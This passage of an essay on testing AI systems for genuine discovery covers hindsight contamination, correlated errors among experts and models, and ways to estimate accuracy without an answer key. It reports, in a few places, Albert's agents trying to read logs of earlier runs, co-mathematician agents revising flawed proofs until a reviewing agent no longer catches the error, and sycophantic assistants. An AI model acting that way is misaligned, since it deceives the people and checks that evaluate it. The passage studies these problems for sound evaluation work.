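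This design needs only two collections of papers and a judge, but hindsight can affect the test at several points. The language model had read papers published after the cutoff. People also edited the questions before freezing them, and Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, says one edit reframed a question for the historical test. One question, as the paper summarises it, is whether observations by the James Webb telescope had confirmed predictions made before its launch, which came a year after the cutoff. The collection of later papers also included results from extra searches for the planets named in the questions, which made it easier to find a paper that addressed those questions.

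To check for hindsight, Mao repeated the test with four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024, the last of them after the language model's training ended. The share of the model's questions that scientists answered hardly changed at the last cutoff, so the model probably wasn't relying on results in its training data. It may simply generate broad questions that almost any later paper touches. This is a simpler explanation than Mao's, which is that the model had memorised which topics would matter. Memorisation also wouldn't explain why scientists took up almost all of its questions after the last cutoff, since its training data included nothing from that period.

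The scoring is a bigger problem, because two people who independently labelled 90 items agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mao concludes that the categories are unreliable and that the percentages depend on who does the judging, though the comparisons between systems held up under three judges. Mao has also frozen 200 new questions to score against papers published from 2027 to 2030. No model can have read those papers yet, but the results won't be available for years.

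### Worlds with different laws

The last design replaces expert opinion with a known answer. A researcher programs a simulated world with its own laws, gives the system instruments to experiment with, and compares the laws it reports with the programmed ones. The answer can't be in the system's training data unless the researcher's laws are too close to familiar ones.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five such worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules and between three and six instruments. A system called Albert, which can run on different language models, had up to 24 hours to propose and test hypotheses. In the chemistry world, it found all five rules with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world,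 it found every causal relationship with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. It found no more than three rules in any of the other worlds with either model.

This is good evidence against the view that language models can only recombine rules they have already seen. It is weaker evidence against Zahavy's view, which concerns discoveries made when data are scarce, because Albert could run any number of experiments in 24 hours.

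The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. If a model has a 40% chance of finding a rule in one run, it has a 78% chance of finding it at least once in three. ARIA also didn't subtract points for wrong rules, so a system could list dozens of guesses without lowering its score. Judges built on Gemini and GPT decided which rules counted, though people checked many of the results.

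Answers can leak even when the world is invented. In early runs, Albert's agents sometimes found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them, so ARIA had to isolate the runs. ARIA keeps the laws secret so that they don't enter future training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how strange the laws are. ARIA also worries that worlds designed with the help of language models may be easy for language models to guess.

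The designer's program provides an independent check on answers about these worlds, but it is hard to see how to write such a program for history. A simulated archive could test whether a system weighs conflicting documents sensibly, though not whether it understands a real historical figure such as John Dee.

### Why rediscovery favours accepted ideas

Tests of rediscovery usually take their questions from textbooks, so a system scores well by reaching ideas that experts came to accept. A true idea that the field had overlooked or not yet accepted would count as a failure.

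The ether shows how much the date of scoring matters. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, many physicists kept believing in the ether after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 failed to detect the earth's motion through it. Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through the ether, which would hide the effect. If judges in 1895 had scored a model by what leading physicists then thought, they would have marked Lorentz's proposal as a good answer and abolishing the ether as a bad one, while judges in 1925 would have done the opposite.

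A test that includes only successful discoveries also hides a system's false alarms. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier attributed irregularities in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune where he predicted. He later explained Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. A system that always proposes a hidden planet would pass a test that includes Neptune and leaves out Vulcan. A fair test needs both cases, along with ordinary anomalies that turned out to be measurement errors, so that a system can't score well just by favouring bold ideas.

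### A protocol

Suppose an archive wants to know whether a system can tell who wrote anonymous pamphlets. Its cataloguers have learned from publishers' account books who wrote 60 of them, and have not told anyone. They should first describe the kind of pamphlet the test covers and draw 20 of the 60 at random, because choosing by hand would let them pick cases that suit the system. The account books will contradict the accepted attribution in some cases. Those cases should stay in the test, because a system that repeats accepted attributions will get them wrong.

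Someone who doesn't know the answers, and so can't hint at them, should write the prompts. The cataloguers should put the answers in a file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. They should keep the file offline until the system has finished. The system should run with web search turned off or with every page it opens logged.

They also need to fix the scoring rule before they see any replies, including what happens if the system names two people. To set a pass mark, they can estimate how often an informed guess would succeed by giving the same material to weaker systems and to historians outside the project. If that rate is 20%, then 12 correct answers out of the 20 is a good pass mark, because a guesser would reach it in about one in 10,000 tests, while a system that is right 80% of the time would reach it in 99% of them.

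That calculation assumes one attempt at each pamphlet. If the system gets three attempts and the cataloguers accept any correct answer among them, the guesser's chance on each pamphlet rises from 20% to 49%, and its chance of passing rises from one in 10,000 to about 22%. So the number of attempts has to be part of the plan. If the system needs several attempts, it should choose its final answer without help from anyone who knows the right one.

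Afterwards the archive should publish the prompts, all 20 replies and the logs. It should also list any runs that crashed, any trial runs on other pamphlets and any other systems it tried, even if it wants to write only about the one that passed.

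## Making sure the experts judge independently

The archive in that example could test the system because its cataloguers had account books. For most anonymous pamphlets no such record exists, so the archive has to ask specialists whether the system's answer is right. In several common situations, the specialists may well agree with a wrong answer.

### Agreement that doesn't depend on the truth

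The experts may have read the system's answer before forming a view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced ones rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. The experimenters chose the number of wrong suggestions, so the effect in practice may be larger or smaller.

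Experts who form a view before seeing the system's answer can still be swayed by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions unaided and then again with a language model's help. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 65% of the time. The figure was 92% if they thought none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, and 35% if they thought at least one did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a physician already inclined to accept an answer may read its sources generously. Because an expert's final verdict can depend on the system, the archive should treat her first verdict as the independent one.

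The system may also have learned to give answers that people like, because developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, summarises research showing that such assistants can give answers that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth, and that raters may reward these answers if they are well written. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system whose AI agents review each other's mathematics. If an agent can't fix a flawed argument, it can keep revising it until the reviewing agent no longer detects the error, even though the argument is still flawed.

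A prompt can reveal the user's opinion as easily as it can reveal a known answer. If a historian mentions that she has long suspected a certain author, and the system names that author, it may only be repeating her opinion. A prompt can also reveal where an error is. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports that AI models did not work out on their own that certain published results were wrong, but could follow the argument well once a person had pointed to the flaw. Anyone who saw only the final answer would overestimate what the model had done on its own.

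Finally, the experts and the system may have learned from the same texts. If everyone has relied on a biographer's attribution since 1950, the experts are contaminated just as a system can be, and hiding the system's answer from them does not fix this.

### What ten experts are worth

Suppose ten palaeographers date a manuscript, and each is typically wrong by about 30 years. If their errors are independent, the average of their dates will typically be wrong by only 30/√10, or about 9 years. But if they all trained on the same handbook, their errors will tend to go in the same direction, and averaging will help much less.

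Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If each judge's error has variance σ², the variance of the average of n judgements is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent judges, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. So a correlated panel is as accurate as a smaller independent one, whose size is

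effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten judges and a correlation r of 0.5, the effective number of judges is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The average of their dates would typically be wrong by 22 years. Adding more palaeographers of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate and that their verdicts count equally. It uses the correlation between their errors rather than between their verdicts, because accurate judges often give the same answer just by being right. Measuring that correlation requires knowing the correct answers to some similar questions.

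Averaging also assumes that the judges' errors average out to zero over many questions. If the handbook makes everyone date manuscripts 40 years too early, the average will be 40 years too early however many people contribute. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging reduces their random errors to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel is almost as biased as one person.

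The effective number of experts can overstate how much evidence a vote provides. Suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. One expert's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if all ten judge independently and agree, the ratio is 4^10, or about a million. Now suppose that on half of all questions the ten repeat the same textbook, which is also right 80% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, which gives 1.8 effective experts and implies a likelihood ratio of 4^1.8, or about 12, for a unanimous verdict. The actual ratio is only about 4.5, little stronger evidence than one expert's verdict, because when all ten agree they are usually repeating the textbook.

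### When several AI models agree

A user who can't find ten experts may ask several AI models instead, or ask one model many times. Asking one model repeatedly is a poor check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined cases in which GPT-4.1, a model since surpassed, gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 80% of 50 attempts. That answer was wrong in 48% of these cases. The model's most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so its consistency was hardly any sign of accuracy.

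Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers seem plausible to people and models alike. But more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may not be much better at exposing the mistakes that remain.

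In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between four and six independent judges. This comparison favours people, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had given.

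Voting can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best model was right on 91%. On 98% of questions, at least one model was right, but a user who doesn't know the answers can't tell which one. Voting did help in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 AI judges labelling products were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but together still did better than any one of them.

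Choosing models from different companies may not do much to prevent them from making the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

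They also describe a check that needs no answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, they must share an error. However, the check misses the shared error if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often every model is wrong at once, which is the problem in the textbook example. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. The models all failed together on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2% predicted from the correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

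### What an endorsement rests on

Barnes's account of prediction helps decide which verdicts to count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Barnes starts from the fact that scientists treat each other's opinions as evidence. In his sense, a scientist endorses a theory if she publicly gives it a probability at least as high as the person evaluating it does, and high enough that the theory's later success would add to her credibility. A known consequence of the theory is a novel confirmation relative to her if she didn't base her endorsement on observations of that consequence, regardless of how anyone came up with the theory.

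Suppose a scholar argues from a pamphlet's spelling that a certain printer wrote it, and the paper it is printed on matches his stock. The match is a novel confirmation only if the paper was not already one of her reasons for naming him.

Barnes also explains why people are suspicious of a scientist who endorses a theory after seeing that it fits the evidence. The scientist may be giving in to social pressure and stating more confidence than her evidence justifies. An expert who has just read a famous AI system's answer may be under similar pressure.

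When we compare a system with an expert, each one's answer tests the other's. This suggests counting a match as independent only if the expert's reasons don't include the system's answer or the other experts' verdicts, and the system's answer doesn't rest on the expert's opinion. Nobody can apply this rule unless each expert writes down her reasons. She should also give a probability, because on Barnes's account a stronger endorsement makes a stronger prediction, so an expert who is 95% sure risks more than one who is 55% sure.

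An expert's verdict can still be useful after they have seen the system's answer. If a historian first hears a name from the system and then finds a signed draft in that person's papers, the draft is excellent evidence. But people often don't know what makes them confident. The radiologists presumably thought they were judging the mammograms. So it is safer to control what the experts see than to ask them afterwards what influenced them.

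### Why simulated experts are a poor substitute

Consulting experts is slow and expensive, so evaluators might ask a language model what the experts would say. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) tested this approach using 277 professional philosophers who had answered questions from a large survey of the profession. Shi and Haupt gave seven language models each philosopher's specialisms, education and similar details, and asked the models to answer as that person would.

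The simulated philosophers disagreed much less than the real ones. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the real answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, which was 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the simulated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave all the philosophers the same view on ten questions.

The models also exaggerated what specialists have in common. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations the difference averaged 69 points. In four models, simulated philosophers of biology were much more likely than others to think that personal identity is biological, although the survey found no significant difference.

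Part of the lost disagreement probably arises because Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most probable answer every time. If 70% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view, even a model with a perfect estimate of that share will answer "accept" for all of them. The real philosophers also answered only 19% of the questions, while the models answered between 36% and 70%, so the two sets of answers aren't fully comparable. Some of the specialist groups in the sample had fewer than five members, so Shi and Haupt checked those results against the full survey.

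These problems matter less if somebody only wants to know what most philosophers think. But a panel of simulated experts will probably seem closer to unanimous than a panel of real ones, and its agreement with the system's answer can't replace the agreement of real experts.

### Known good and known bad samples

Before relying on a system's agreement, we can test how easily it agrees. Lavinda's protocol tests an AI system like a laboratory instrument, using samples whose quality the tester already knows. The samples are a correct set of results and copies that each contain an error. The tester first asks for a routine evaluation, then says that an authority thinks something is wrong, without saying what, and finally asks for a line-by-line check.

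Lavinda tried this on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, using one correct version and five versions with errors of student-style results from the synthesis of adipic acid. ChatGPT found three of the five errors in the routine evaluation. It found the other two after a message saying that a teaching assistant had found a problem, and it still identified all five in the final check.

One of the errors ChatGPT first missed was a volume given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It used the figure in litres, rearranged the calculation to fit and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. When challenged, it identified the wrong unit but kept the same yield, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. Spotting an error and correcting it are separate abilities, so a tester should score both.

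The correct sample is meant to catch a system that finds fault with everything. ChatGPT kept its correct calculation for that sample but began to raise vague doubts, and later called the melting point "almost too good". All six of its replies to the challenge opened by granting that the teaching assistant had a point.

The trial was small, with one run for each version, and Lavinda graded the answers knowing which samples were bad. The challenge always came second, so the improvement may have come from a second look rather than the claim of authority. The claim was also true for five of the six samples, so a system that always gave in would have done well. A harder test would have the authority vouch for some of the bad samples too. If the system then withdrew an error it had already found, its agreement with an expert who had stated an opinion would be worth very little.

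### Collecting the verdicts

When the archive plans a review of a pamphlet whose author nobody knows, it should look for specialists who trained in different places and rely on different sources, and leave out anyone who has already heard the system's answer. Agreement between two historians from rival schools may be stronger evidence than agreement among ten students of the same professor.

Each specialist should answer first, alone and in writing, giving a name, a probability and the main reasons. A generous deadline will help, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made people in a pathology experiment stick more closely to an AI's estimate. As in the test with the account books, the person who writes the system's prompt shouldn't know what the specialists think.

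Experts can answer first and still benefit from the system's help. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The archive can let its specialists revise their answers later, as long as it keeps the first ones and counts only those as independent.

The specialists' first answers may all differ from the system's because none of them had thought of its candidate. In that case, the archive should ask a second group of specialists to judge the arguments themselves, some by the system and some by historians, without saying who wrote which. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that fluency, formatting and a confident tone can influence even expert judges, so an editor should put all the arguments into the same format and a similar style. The reviewers should also guess the source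 of each argument. If they usually guess correctly, the editing hasn't hidden it.

Some of the arguments should be ones the archive knows are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that judges' scores can't reveal an error shared by all the judges without some outside standard or extra assumptions. The archive can supply a standard by using pamphlets whose authors it knows from unpublished account books. It can ask the system to argue for the wrong author of some pamphlets and the right author of others, so that the bad arguments are as polished as the good ones. The reviewers need to see arguments for the right author too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would look careful.

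Suppose the reviewers accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A reviewer's acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which would raise the probability that an attribution is right from 50% to 67%. If the reviewers accept only 5% of the wrong answers, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 94%.

The archive needs a fair number of wrong answers to tell these cases apart. If a reviewer rejects all ten wrong answers in an archive, their true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as 26%, since a reviewer with that rate would reject all ten about one time in twenty. If the reviewer rejects all of 30, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. The same answers show how often the reviewers make mistakes together, which gives an estimate of r for this panel and this kind of question.

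## Reading disagreements when the system may be better than the experts

Most evaluations mark a system wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts. This does little harm while the experts make far fewer mistakes than the system. As the system improves, more of the disagreements come from the experts' mistakes, and a system better than every expert will have right answers marked wrong.

### What an agreement rate can tell us

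Suppose a panel of specialists and a system answer the same questions. Let e be the share that the panel gets right, and A the share on which the two give the same answer. Whenever they give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so these questions add equally to both scores. The system can pull ahead only on the other questions, which make up 1 − A of the total:

system's accuracy − e ≤ 1 − A

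The panel is right on only a share e of all the questions, so it can't be right on more matches than that. If A is larger than e, the remaining matches must be shared errors, questions on which both give the same wrong answer:

shared errors ≥ A − e

If the panel is right 90% of the time and the system agrees with it 97% of the time, the system can be right at most 93% of the time. Both give the same wrong answer on at least 7% of the questions, which is at least seven in ten of the panel's mistakes. Low agreement also limits how good the system can be, because a perfect system would agree whenever the panel was right. If the system agreed with this panel only 82% of the time, it could be right at most 92% of the time.

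The table compares five systems with a panel that is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

| System | Accuracy | Agreement with panel | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator of the panel | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Imitator that changes one answer in 20 at random | 86% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Better than the panel, independent errors | 95% | 86% | 0.5% |
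| As good as the panel, independent errors | 90% | 82% | 1% |

In a ranking by agreement, the perfect imitator would come first, and the careless imitator would come second despite being the least accurate of the five. The system with 95% accuracy would come fourth.

Regulators of medical tests know this problem well, because a new test is often better than the one they compare it with. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that a new test will agree poorly with the old one whether it is better or worse. It says there is "no statistical solution" for telling which is the case.

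The two bounds are only as accurate as the figure for e. An archive could estimate it from pamphlets with account books, but specialists who judge 90% of those correctly may do worse on pamphlets that left no records.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Statisticians have methods for estimating accuracy when nobody knows any of the right answers. In 1980, S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter published one for two medical tests. Suppose a system and a historian each judge whether Daniel Defoe wrote the pamphlets in a collection, answering yes or no for every pamphlet. Each has two unknown error rates, one for missing Defoe's pamphlets and one for crediting him with other people's. The share of pamphlets that Defoe wrote is a fifth unknown. Their answers provide only three independent figures: how often both say yes, how often only the system does, and how often only the historian does.

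A second collection supplies three more figures and adds only one unknown, its own share of Defoe pamphlets. This gives six equations for six unknowns, which can be solved if Defoe's share differs between the collections. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to software classifiers and note that it needs at least two classifiers and two populations.

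The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both collections and that, among pamphlets with the same true answer, the judges' errors are independent of one another.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model for larger panels and more than two possible answers. For each possible true answer, it estimates how often each judge gives each answer. The calculation can start by treating the majority's answers as correct and estimating each judge's error rates from them. It then gives more accurate judges more weight, re-estimates the probable answers, and repeats until the estimates settle. This model also assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

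A simplified case with two experts, a system and yes-or-no questions shows how agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Assume that each judge is equally accurate on questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no, and better than chance. For each pair of judges, let c be twice their agreement rate minus 1. If their errors are independent, then

(2 × system's accuracy − 1)² = c(system, first expert) × c(system, second expert) / c(two experts)

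Suppose the two experts agree with each other 82% of the time, and the system agrees with each of them 86% of the time. Then c is 0.64 for the two experts and 0.72 for the system paired with either expert. The right-hand side is 0.81 and its square root is 0.9, which gives the system an accuracy of 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for each expert. So we can calculate that the system is more accurate than the experts without using any known answers.

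A different system copies one of the two experts, chosen at random for each question, and then changes one answer in 20. It is right 86% of the time and agrees with each expert 87% of the time, almost the same as before. But the formula puts its accuracy at 96%. Because the formula still gives the correct 90% for each expert, nothing in the results reveals the error.

People and AI systems can err on the same questions without copying one another, because some questions are harder than others. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that, in a standard set of small photographs labelled by people, 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the right answer, compared with 10% of the right labels. Similarly, a damaged manuscript is likely to mislead both a palaeographer and an AI system because it is hard to read.

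More elaborate models allow for dependent errors, but they need assumptions about how the errors depend on each other. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. The FDA recommends reporting results for a range of models. If an AI system's estimated accuracy is below the experts' under some of these models and above it under others, the data can't show which is better.

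### Certifying a system that outperforms its labels

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to show only that a system is more accurate than the average person who labelled the data. For this they need an upper limit on the labellers' average accuracy and a lower limit on the system's.

The rate at which experts agree with each other puts an upper limit on their accuracy. Two experts agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. If they are equally accurate, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, that probability is at least their accuracy squared. Their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate. For example, experts who agree 82% of the time can be right at most 90.6% of the time.

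The system's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority of experts if, on questions the majority gets wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. On those questions, it then repeats the majority's mistake no more often than it gives the right answer, so its agreement rate doesn't overstate its accuracy.

Xu and colleagues applied the limits to 10,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average annotator could be right at most 90.4% of the time, and a language model called SemBERT agreed with the combined human labels 91.9% of the time. Under their assumptions, they were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT was better than the average annotator. On a smaller test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, the best model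 also scored above the human limit, but they were at most 62% confident that it was better than the average annotator.

The assumption about the majority's mistakes is doubtful for a model trained on human labels. Xu and colleagues tested it on generated images in which people had to name the most common colour or shape, and it held. But the networks they tested seem to have been trained on images whose contents were already known, so the networks had no human mistakes to learn. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumption on a small set of questions with known answers.

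The agreement rate can also show that the assumed bound on shared errors is false. If the majority is right 90% of the time and a system agrees with it more than 95% of the time, the system must be repeating more than half of the majority's mistakes, which violates the bound. Above 95%, higher agreement makes the certificate look stronger even though it is no longer valid.

Even a system that is worse than the average expert can earn a certificate. Suppose a large panel answers yes-or-no questions, 80% of them easy and 20% hard, and each member is right on 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The average member is then right 82% of the time. The majority gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so a system that imitates the majority is right about 80% of the time. Members agree with each other 84% of the time, which puts the human limit at about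 92%. The imitator would easily pass because it agrees with the majority 100% of the time.

A system trained to imitate experts can also become better than they are. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which simple models trained to reproduce experts' judgements made better predictions than the experts. A model that learns an expert's usual rule can leave out the expert's occasional slips. It can't correct the rule, though, so this improvement is least likely where the whole profession shares a mistaken belief.

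Later work looks for easier questions to put to the experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers multiple-choice questions that no single specialist can answer, although each specialist can say whether the answer lies in their own field. Suppose a pamphlet has four possible authors and an archive asks the biographer of one, chosen at random, who replies that it isn't by her man. This rules out one of the three wrong answers. A system that is wrong will have chosen that particular name a third of the time, so

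system's accuracy = 1 − 3 × (share of ruled-out names that the system had chosen)

If the system chose the ruled-out name 5% of the time, its accuracy is 85%. At that accuracy, the archive needs more than three times as many replies that only rule out a name as full answers for an equally precise estimate. The approach is promising for attribution because a biographer may be much better at ruling out her own subject than at naming somebody else. But she has to be right when she rules a name out, and a system that learned from her biography may make the same mistakes she does.

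### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert without AI could do a typical one in about a day or less. Most adapt known techniques to a new case, and the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3.

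Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra. They don't say how many errors there were, but if there were four, the specialists had been right on 92% of the problems and Astra had agreed with them on 90%. Anyone who trusted the original answers would have thought Astra slightly worse than the specialists.

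This is good evidence that a current system can be more accurate than specialists on calculations in their own fields. The specialists could find the faulty step and redo the calculation, so they didn't have to rely on Astra's answer. The 98% may still be slightly too high, because Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking the mismatches but don't mention rechecking the matches. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes it more likely that they and Astra made the same error. That still seems improbable when the answer is a long number, unless both used the same faulty formula.

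Sometimes a system and the experts disagree because the question is ambiguous, and neither has made a mistake. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two questions hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they changed the grading to allow for the systems' choices. Likewise, if one man drafted a pamphlet and another revised it, historians and a system may disagree about who "wrote" it because they mean different things by the word.

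### The elliptic-curve seeds

In another case from October 2026, the disagreement was with somebody involved in the events. A widely used standard for digital signatures, adopted in the United States in 2000, relies on mathematical curves generated from numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

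The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the story was that Solinas had produced the seeds by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't remember the exact words, and he died in 2023. People tried to find the phrase, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda organised a bounty for it.

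*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. The story was easy to find in print, so Claude may well have known it already, but it found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

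Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program to check this. When the generator starts from the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, for example, its 1,842nd candidate is the seed of the most popular curve. The match can't be a coincidence, because a search of 10,000 candidates for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years would have less than a one in 10^36 chance of hitting a given 20-byte seed by luck.

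The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda hasn't found a good reason why the NSA skipped the others. This doesn't cast doubt on the origin of the published seeds, because anyone can reproduce them.

If agreement with Solinas had been the only check, evaluators would have marked Claude's answer wrong and given a better score to a model that invented a plausible story about a lost joke. His recollection was still reasonable evidence before October 2026. Historians often have only memories of this kind, and most of those memories will never be checked by a test as decisive as Valsorda's program.

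### Why reviewers have to check some agreements

If further experts review only the cases where a system and a panel disagree, both sides will look too accurate, because the review misses the errors they share. Suppose the system and the panel each answer a yes-or-no question about who wrote each of 1,000 pamphlets. Each is right on 900, and they share 60 errors. They therefore agree on 920 pamphlets, 860 of them correctly, and each is right on 40 of the 80 disagreements.

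Even reviewers who never make a mistake will side with the system in 40 of the disagreements and leave all 920 matches counted as correct. The system then scores 96%, though its true accuracy is 90%. The panel also scores 96%. The overestimate always equals the rate of shared errors, so a perfect imitator, which never disagrees with the panel, would score 100%.

The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and knows of no valid way to estimate a medical test's error rates from it. It says that reviewing the disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. That seems too pessimistic for overall accuracy, because matching answers add equally to both scores and don't affect the difference between them. The 40–40 split correctly shows that the system and the panel are equally accurate, but not whether both are right 90% of the time or 60%.

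The remedy is to review some of the agreements too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a scheme in which each disagreement has a high probability of being reviewed and each agreement has a lower but nonzero one. An investigator who knows these probabilities can generalize from the reviewed cases to the rest, even if the original judges' errors aren't independent, provided the reviewers' verdicts are right.

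In the example, the archive could review all 80 disagreements and a random 92 of the 920 agreements, so that each reviewed agreement represents ten. If six of the 92 are wrong, the archive would estimate 60 shared errors and put the system's accuracy at 90%. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 84% to 93%, so reviewing more agreements would be worthwhile.

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, is an example. A listener checked 197 clips to measure the accuracy of the labels for whether a speaker had finished a turn. The labels were right on 99.3% of the clips where two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% of those where they disagreed, or 97.1% overall after weighting. The listener was wrong on three clips. All seven labellers had disagreed with the listener on those clips, and the dataset's makers sided with the labellers after listening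 again.

### A procedure for the review

The archive should first lock both sets of original answers and clear up any ambiguous questions. It can then draw the sample at random, giving disagreements a higher chance of being selected. As before, the reviewers shouldn't know which arguments came from the system.

Cases where the system and the panel agree need to be disguised, because a reviewer who sees only one answer will guess that both gave it. An editor could pair the agreed answer with the best rival candidate and prepare a serious case for each. Reviewers should also be free to reject both answers or say they can't decide. The FDA warns against discarding unclear results, and suggests reporting the figures twice, with the unclear results counted one way and then the other. If the reviewers can't decide 20 of the 80 disagreements and split the rest evenly, the system could be as much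 as two percentage points better or worse than the panel.

The reviewers also need better evidence than the original panel had, such as a newly opened collection of letters. A third opinion of the same kind doesn't settle much. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one and ran a third test on the 86 results where they differed. The third test agreed with the new one on 55 of them. The researchers still didn't change any results, because the third test was another molecular test with its own limits and they had used it only on the disagreements.

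### When persuasion looks like correction

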